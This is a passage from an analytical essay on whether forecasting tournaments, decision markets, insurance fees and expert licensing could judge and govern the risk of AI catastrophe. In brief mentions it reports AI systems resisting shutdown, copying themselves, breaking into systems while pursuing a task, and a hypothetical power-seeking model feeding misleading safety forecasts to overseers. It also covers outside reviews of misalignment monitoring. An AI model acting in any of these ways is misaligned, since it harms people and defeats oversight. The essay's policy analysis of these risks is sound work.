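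Suppose sceptics start with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and worried people with 50 percent. Everyone then sees evidence that triples the odds, which moves the sceptics to about 3 percent and the worried to 75 percent. If four traders in five are sceptics, and neither side can persuade the other, the last trader's belief will average about 17 percent. Traders on both sides who want to be paid should therefore report 17 percent. If four in five were worried, they should report about 61 percent. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the reports differ only because the mix of traders is different.

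Brown and McCormick considered this kind of market for their own project and concluded that it makes traders truthful only if they have a common prior. They thought it might still be useful without that guarantee. For example, if the mix of traders stayed the same, it might show that new evidence had moved both sides in the same direction.

### Would a correct minority lose money?

The main objection to all these schemes is that they reward consensus and punish people who are right when most others are wrong. Suppose a forecaster in a reciprocal scoring contest believes that a danger has a 20 percent chance, but expects the other team's median to be 2 percent. She will earn the most by writing 2 percent. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake, which would raise her answer. If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth,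 in their model she reports 6.5 percent. A larger prize would buy more effort, but it would also push her closer to 2 percent.

A forecaster may be in the minority because she knows something others don't. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has read an important untranslated article. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent, so she can safely use it in her forecast. But on a team of twelve, as in the COVID-19 study, that chance is 28 percent. Even if one person finds it, the other team's median forecast won't move much unless that person can persuade teammates.

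Srinivasan and colleagues have a stronger reply. Under their assumptions, an honest trader expects the last forecast to equal her own, on average. Suppose the market is at 10 percent and she has learned something that justifies 40 percent. Everyone after her will see her forecast, infer what she learned and take it into account. Later evidence may move the forecast up or down, but on average she expects it to stay at 40 percent. The market therefore pays her for changing the consensus, much as the stock market pays the first person to notice that a company is in trouble.

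This reply works for a minority with better evidence whom others recognise as informed, but not for a minority with a better prior or for someone the others take for a crank. An ordinary market would pay that person if the event happened, even if nobody had believed her. But it couldn't pay her for being right about extinction, so the fairer comparison is with a committee whose members earn nothing for being accurate. A market that rewards people for persuading others may be an improvement on that committee. The danger is that a government would treat the result as if events had tested it. If nearly everyone shared a mistaken view of AI, the mistake would enter the welfare measure and traders would approve policies based on it.

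### Settling on evidence

Dissenters would have a better chance if they could submit their evidence along with their forecasts. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose a market that pays for both and can settle bets using the evidence itself. Their main example is a bet on which of two AI models is better at a task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and each question counts in favor of a model that answers it correctly. A language model checks the submissions, and traders who disagree with its verdict can stake money to dispute it.

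The market settles once it has collected a set number of questions. Suppose there are 200, and model A answers 70 percent correctly while model B answers 60 percent. The market then picks the winner at random, with odds that favour the higher score. Under one possible setting, model A would have an 88 percent chance of winning. The randomness limits what anyone can gain by hiding evidence. If a trader withheld one question that only model A could answer, and neither model could answer its replacement, model A's chance would fall by only about one percentage point. Hossain and colleagues show that no trader can gain more than a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting beliefs, whatever the other traders do.

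This partly answers the consensus objection, because a trader's evidence counts even if she persuades nobody. But the test questions in the example directly measure what the bet is about, and nothing does that for extinction. If every piece of evidence had equal weight, a thousand uneventful days with a powerful AI system would outweigh one discovery that the system had been deceiving its owners. Someone would have to decide how much more the discovery should count, and people who disagree about AI would probably disagree about that too. The language model that checks the evidence would also be a poor judge of whether such models are dangerous.

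## What have forecasters said about AI catastrophe, and how well have they done?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes. The institute used reciprocal scoring on the question of extinction.

Participants forecast first on their own, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. For dates after 2030, the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. It also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

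The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
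| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 percent), but much less likely to kill everyone (0.074 percent).

Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has thought of yet, that it might attack to stop people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

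Disagreement about whether powerful AI was coming does not explain most of the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world as much as if it could. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, which was still six times as high.

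Percentages this small may depend heavily on the question's format. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if people answered in odds, such as one in 10,000, than if they gave a percentage. An institute employee, commenting on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but added that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of very unlikely events.

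### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the prizes for persuasion. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because the answers to such distant questions would never embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

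The second finding suggests a bias. The first would also follow from the belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it is more capable than people. Someone who believes this should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

The format may also have been at fault. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback. According to a reader of the announcement, 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast therefore partly reflects who was willing to spend months on the subject.

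The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This would matter if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

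### What the first answers showed

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The biggest surprises were in AI, where both groups had expected much slower progress. These are the chances they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
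|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results all happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. Counted as one surprise, they are only about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', which is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the results were independent, multiplying the chances would give a ratio of about 65.

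Both groups overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no sign that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

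The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The settled questions were unlikely to reveal a strong correlation, because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. Similar answers would earn them similar accuracy scores even if their forecasts for 2100 differed.

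### Faster than almost anyone expected

Forecasts made since the tournament have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, checks his own predictions and other people's. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

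The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

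By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies came closest but slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters, though, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do but roughly right about how quickly it changes the world, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on both.

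### The search for a decisive question

After the tournament, the institute tried to find out what would change people's minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

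The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to increased attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

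One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. It used the example of a sceptic who starts at 1 percent to show how little even a good question could change a sceptic's forecast. If an event with a 20 percent chance happened, the sceptic's forecast might rise to about 3.4 percent, and if it didn't, the forecast might fall to 0.4 percent.

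The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of lethal technologies, or of AI systems doing harm in pursuit of power. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are closer to such evidence than anything available in 2023, but Anthropic attributed the break-ins by its own models to recklessness in pursuing a task, which is different from seeking power.

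Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried. But they disagreed about when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute extended the period to 1,000 years and included disasters short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population, the sceptics' median probability rose to 30 percent and the worried group's to 40 percent.

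The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the other group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to show which comparison is better. Both groups would have updated their views on learning, among other things, whether their own peers had changed their minds. This could be a reasonable way to learn from people they trust, but it could also keep each group's views from changing.

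Some sceptics still thought the danger was serious. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms very good professionals at almost all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters gave the same chance and expected it in 2047.

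Dates like the panel's 2050, which is 24 years away, may not mean much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in one from 2023. It leaves open whether researchers were learning from progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

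AI nearly reached another of the survey's forecasts before the survey closed. Panelists estimated how long a software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The median forecast was about three and a half hours for both experts and superforecasters. On 8 May, METR reported that a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

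*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that the institute's panel made from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

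The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The last row of this table shows the median forecast of four leading AI models on 10 September, as reported in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
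| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high in that scenario as in the slow one, where AI is only a capable assistant. Part of that difference may come from other things that forecasters associate with rapid progress, such as weak regulation.

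The experts' 5 percent is less than half the 12 percent that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, although AI has advanced much faster than the tournament's participants expected. The two panels consist of different people, and the earlier one drew heavily on effective altruists, so the difference is better evidence of how much a median depends on whom the organisers invite than of experts becoming less worried.

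The AI models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how AI systems' forecasting skill declines on questions that differ from traditional ones. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe is very different from traditional ones, and the models may partly be repeating what people have written about it.

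### From short questions to a single catastrophe

If we prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction to the experts' 3 percent because superforecasters have better records, we are assuming that the skill behind those records also works on questions about extinction. There are good reasons to think some of it does. Superforecasters have learned how often dramatic predictions fail, and they tend to notice when an argument needs many things to go a particular way. If a story about extinction has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole story has only about a 33 percent chance.

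Superforecasters also seem to correct themselves. In 2022 they were the slowest group to foresee AI progress. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, those on the panel raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They now expect faster progress than the experts do, with AI reliably completing eight-hour software tasks by 2028 rather than 2030.

The case against is that people do well on short questions mostly by expecting the near future to resemble the recent past. Predicting no change did as well as individual forecasters on the tournament's first 38 questions, and it would also have been right about extinction every time so far. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that were settled within about two years. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues themselves warned that forecasting contests are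 poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

The best short-term forecasters also disagree about the danger from AI. A reader of the tournament's announcement noted that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, both gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. These are only two examples, and the reader admitted to being worried about AI.

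Even waiting until 2100 will do little to settle whose forecast was better. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then at 99.62 percent, and the experts put it at 97 percent. If humanity survives, that will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1.

Many more of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If he has, the superforecasters will have made another large error. But in 2022 they also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and put it at only 1 percent, so they could be wrong about when AGI arrives and still hold their view of the danger.

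## Could such an institution decide whether a dangerous AI system goes ahead?

A government can't wait until 2100 to learn which forecasters were right about AI before deciding whether to allow a dangerous system. Suppose a company applies this year to train a model much stronger than any existing one. In a hybrid institution, the public's representatives would decide how much danger to accept, and forecasters would estimate how much there is. A rule written in advance would then use both to determine whether the application is approved, delayed or refused.

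### One application, step by step

To keep the example simple, a catastrophe here means human extinction. The institution would need these inputs:

| Input | Who supplies it | Figure in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of extinction from one approval | The legislature | 0.5% |
| Weights for income, health and other goods | The legislature | A published welfare formula |
| The company's test results and safeguards | The company, with outside evaluators checking | A confidential file |
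| National welfare if humanity survives | A decision market | 0.52 with the model, 0.50 without |
| Chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack costing over $1 billion within a year | A decision market | 12% with the model, 9% without |
| Chance that the model causes extinction | Two separate panels, each paid for predicting the other's median | 0.4% |

The agency running the process refuses the application if the welfare market doesn't clearly favour it, or if the panels' estimate is above 5 percent, ten times the limit. It approves if the estimate is 0.5 percent or less. If the estimate falls between those figures, the company waits 90 days, improves its safeguards and applies again. The cyberattack prices determine how much insurance the company must buy. If such an attack costs $5 billion on average, the extra 3 percentage points add $150 million in expected damage. On these figures, the agency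 approves the application.

A 0.5 percent limit on extinction risk is high. With eight billion people alive, each approval at the limit would mean 40 million expected deaths, and ten such approvals would together carry a 4.9 percent chance of extinction. The legislature might set a limit on total risk for the decade and deduct the risk of each approved system from it.

Legislators could also replace the fixed limit with a score for extinction in the welfare measure. If they scored it at zero, the model would be worth having at any risk below 3.8 percent. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 percent would require a score of about −3.5. With that score, the threshold would rise to about 1 percent if the model would raise welfare to 0.54, whereas a fixed limit would stay the same. Voters who would accept more danger in return for more cures should therefore prefer the score.

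The law must also set a baseline for measuring the risk. If a company is refused, it may lose its lead to a careless one, so refusal also carries some danger. If the chance of extinction this decade is 2.0 percent with the model and 1.8 percent without it, approval adds only 0.2 percentage points. Every applicant would argue that its model adds little risk or makes the world safer, and the panels would have to judge that claim too.

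### When estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent

The panels' figure of 0.4 percent could hide wide disagreement. Suppose five forecasters privately put the chance at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2 and 10 percent. The outcome then depends on how the law combines these estimates.

| Method | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.4% | Approve |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together) | 0.7% | Delay |
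| Ordinary average | 2.5% | Delay |
| Highest estimate | 10% | Refuse |

The ordinary average is correct for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. But one forecaster supplies 2 of its 2.5 points, so a single determined pessimist could hold up any model. The median avoids this by ignoring how worried the minority is, so the company would still get its approval even if the two most worried forecasters both said 99 percent. Paying the panels to predict each other would also hide the disagreement, so the agency would also have to collect private estimates without paying forecasters to agree on them.

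Choosing a method requires judging who tends to be right and deciding, as a matter of values, how far to defer to a frightened minority. Legislators would have to choose before any application arrived, because otherwise each side would argue for whichever method suited it.

Waiting for evidence would rarely settle the matter. Suppose an official thinks the 0.1 percent and 10 percent views are equally likely, so her average estimate is about 5 percent. To lower it to 0.5 percent, she would need test results 24 times as likely under the low view as under the high one. The Forecasting Research Institute expected even one of its best questions to narrow the gap between sceptics and worried experts only slightly.

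A delay can also make the model safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and guard their models, and is not fixed in advance. Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive, put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. In that time it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Nobody knows how much these fixes lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

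A small reduction in the chance of extinction could be enough to justify a delay. In the example, a 90-day delay loses a quarter of a year of extra welfare, or 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. If each future year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, extinction would lose the equivalent of about 33 years at 0.52, or 17. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.005/17, or about 0.03 percentage points, provided nobody less careful gets ahead in the meantime.

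### What outsiders can check

All these estimates depend on facts that the company holds. Anthropic's dealings with the testing organisation METR show how hard it is for outsiders to get them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case that its models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The headings of its argument give probabilities in words, not percentages. For instance, it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one did. A reader who takes these to mean 5 percent and 60 percent would put the risk at up to 2 percent and delay the model in the example. A reader who takes them to mean 0.5 percent and 80 percent would put it at up to 0.1 percent and approve the model.

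That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made Anthropic's monitoring seem weaker to them than the published evidence had.

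Traders in a market would have seen only the public version, so their prices would have been too reassuring. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to be dangerous, rather than because of safeguards or training. That reason would not hold if a developer applied to train a much stronger model.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an earlier project in which deep access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. METR also thinks that periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than judging one model on the day of its public release. For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from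 the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could now disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

Companies can't publish all their safety information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, so the company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and lets them publish their conclusions. The panels in the example could work under the same terms. Two groups of perhaps twenty forecasters could read the confidential file, with no contact between the groups, and publish only their estimates. Someone would have to choose the forecasters, so this arrangement loses one attraction of a market, which is that anyone can take part.

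An open market might still gather information from people no evaluator thinks to interview. An engineer who had seen a worrying test result could bet anonymously on more cyberattacks, much as Disgruntled Jones could bet against his chief executive. Her employer would probably treat the bet as insider trading and dismiss her, so the law would have to protect such bets. That law would also protect an engineer who bet on an attack and deliberately left a security flaw for the attackers to use.

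### Who would be trading?

The company applying for approval would have far more at stake than anyone else. Suppose approval is worth $10 billion to it, and informed traders expect welfare to be 0.50 if the model is approved. The company offers to buy any number of welfare contracts at 0.52, overpaying by 2 cents on each. Its opponents would have to sell it 500 billion contracts to wipe out its gain. At 0.52 each, those would cost $260 billion, about four times the total traded on prediction markets in 2025. If they sold it only 500 million, the approval would cost the company $10 million.

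Rival developers would gain from a refusal, so they might bet the other way. That could make the price more accurate, or it could let whichever side had more money set the price. A ban on trading by the applicant would not cover its investors. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, and anyone who held enough shares in a listed developer could lose money in the decision market and make it back on the shares.

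AI systems would be trading too, since they now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Thousands of accounts running the same model could look like independent traders while making the same mistakes. The models might also have an interest in the result. One that planned to seize power would have reason to forecast that its successor was safe, and its excellent record on elections and interest rates would make that forecast more persuasive. Developers already ask their models about risk. Anthropic's risk report, for example, includes a review by its own AI, Claude, of the risk assessment. An agency could exclude the applicant's models from the panels and use several companies' systems, but those systems learned from much of the same text and could still share mistakes.

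The pace of development makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Panels that predict each other can report within days, and a decision market can run for two weeks, so the institution could decide in time. But if a new generation of models came out every six months, a contract on harms over two years would settle after four more generations, and traders' reputations would always depend on forecasts about models that developers had already replaced.

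### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Futarchy normally lets traders repeal a bad policy, but repeal would not help if a model had already copied itself elsewhere or been stolen. Wrongly refusing a model delays its benefits by months or years, because the company can apply again. Approval should therefore require more evidence than refusal, whereas under Hanson's basic rule any clear gain over the status quo is enough.

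The same imbalance rules out the standard fix for misleading conditional prices, which is to make some decisions at random. Some of the random approvals would go to models that everyone expected to be dangerous. If a model has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and the government randomly approves one such application in a thousand, expected deaths average 800,000 per application. Prices would still not reflect the risk of extinction, because the bets pay only survivors.

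Random refusals, which Hanson prefers, are less objectionable because they only cause a delay and anger the applicant. But nobody would learn from them what a dangerous model does.

### Charging for the risk

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes leaving the decision to the company but making it buy disaster insurance from the government, at a price based on experts' forecasts. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely it was.

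The survey would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents predicted. Suppose the question is whether a certain disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening. If 30 percent say yes, but respondents had predicted 15 percent on average, yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and no scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Respondents can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes yes will tend to think yes is more common than the rest expect.

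This is better for dissenters than paying for agreement, since a minority can win if it is larger than people predicted. One weakness, which Trout acknowledges in a footnote, is that the predictions must come from people's private knowledge, not from a recent survey. He would therefore bar participants from running their own surveys just beforehand. But forecasters now publish estimates of AI risk several times a year, so anyone can look up what experts think. If participants already know how common an answer is, it can't turn out to be more common than they predicted.

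Developers would also want to understate the danger, because they pay the fee. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for good answers, or leaving out a developer's own answer when the agency calculates its fee. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees, so they might exaggerate those competitors' risks instead. Trout would have independent experts make up most of the survey, fine collusion heavily and reward people who report it.

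In theory, the fee works well for disasters that the economy would survive. If the government puts the cost of a disaster at $1 trillion and the experts put its probability at 0.1 percent, the fee is $1 billion. At 10 percent it is $100 billion, and a company that expects to earn $20 billion from the model won't train it. The same calculation fails for extinction. If the government valued extinction at $80 quadrillion, as in the earlier liability example, even a one-in-a-million chance would mean a fee of $80 billion. At almost any probability that forecasters have given, the fee would amount to a ban unless the government chose a smaller figure for the harm, which would be another way of setting a public limit on risk.

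The revenue would help pay for safety research through a formula that gives more to projects with many backers. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the formula would raise its total to (√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)², or $16 million. A project given $4 million by one backer would get nothing extra, since (√4)² is 4.

Trout prefers his scheme to heavy damages for near misses, which he thinks would send companies a noisy signal and might lead them to invest in lawyers instead of safety. An advance fee is clearer, but he would base it on the computation used in training, adjusted for efficiency. Anthropic expects the computation needed for dangerous models to fall, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The agency would have to keep updating its adjustment, or the fee would miss the models it was meant for.

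A secondary risk market would let investors trade liability that an insurer had taken on. An insurer might sell $100 million of bonds whose holders lose everything if the developer's models cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year. If buyers who are indifferent to risk want an extra 3 percent in interest, they are assuming about a 3 percent chance of loss. A jump to 8 percent on the day the company announced a new model would be a useful warning from people with money at stake. The market would cover only harms that leave courts and bondholders in place. Auctioning a few training permits each year would not solve that problem, because the permits would go to whoever expected the largest profit rather than the one least likely to cause a disaster.

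Other proposals would make forecasts public and leave their use to others. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes linking forecasts to action. A donor could promise $100 million for defence if an AI-enabled cyberattack does $1 billion of damage, and release part of it once a trusted forecast puts the chance of such an attack at 5 percent. The donor need not believe the attack will happen. The post warns that the real threat may be one nobody wrote a question about, and that people can use forecasts as propaganda by asking a sympathetic crowd leading questions.

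*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide register where any person, institution or AI system could record predictions. The register would reward predictions that came true and pass part of the reward to earlier predictions that had influenced them. It would score claims that nobody can check in time using peers' forecasts and other stand-ins, and label those scores provisional. Keeping the two kinds of score apart is sensible, because otherwise a forecaster's record on next year's cyberattacks would make her estimate of extinction risk look more reliable than it is. The register is only a proposal and is not intended to make decisions. The paper lists shared errors among AI models and forecasts that influence their own outcomes as unsolved risks.

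### Markets or licences?

The main rival to these institutions is expert licensing. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace progress at the frontier. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, explains that government agencies or testers they license would examine each frontier model, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

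Suppose the application from the start of this section has a panel average of 2.5 percent. Four possible systems would treat it differently:

| System | Who can approve | Who can stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory markets | The agency | The agency | The agency decides, after seeing the forecasts |
| Market veto | The agency, if the forecasts allow | The agency or the forecasts | A 90-day delay |
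| Full market control | Welfare prices | Welfare prices | Approval, because 0.52 is above 0.50 |
| Expert licensing | The agency | The agency | Depends on the tests and the agency's own standard |

Full market control is a poor choice here, even though it leaves no official to lobby or bribe and gives traders more reason to do research because the price decides something. A rule based on welfare prices would approve the model even if it were almost certain to kill everyone. Adding a panel's estimate of the extinction risk corrects that, but then the panel makes the most important decision and the market only estimates the benefits.

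A market veto could block a model but never approve one, so most forecasting errors would cause delays rather than deaths. It would also restrain an agency that had grown too close to the industry. But rivals could spend money in the market to delay a model, and the applicant could spend heavily to keep the veto from applying. A reassuring price might also make officials less careful, even though the price wouldn't measure the risk of extinction.

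Advisory markets are the easiest to defend, because a manipulated price would do limited harm and an agency could ignore it. Officials could use them to spot a rise in cyberattacks or fraud before it appeared in official statistics. But officials could also ignore an accurate price. A law could at least make this embarrassing by requiring them to explain in writing whenever they approved a model despite unfavorable forecasts.

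Licensing's greatest strength is access to information that outside traders lack. An evaluator inside the company can read the confidential file, ask for another test and insist on a repair, while a trader can only buy or sell. The evaluator can also give reasons, which a court can review. Amodei would keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had complied with every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him, but considers even the industry's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

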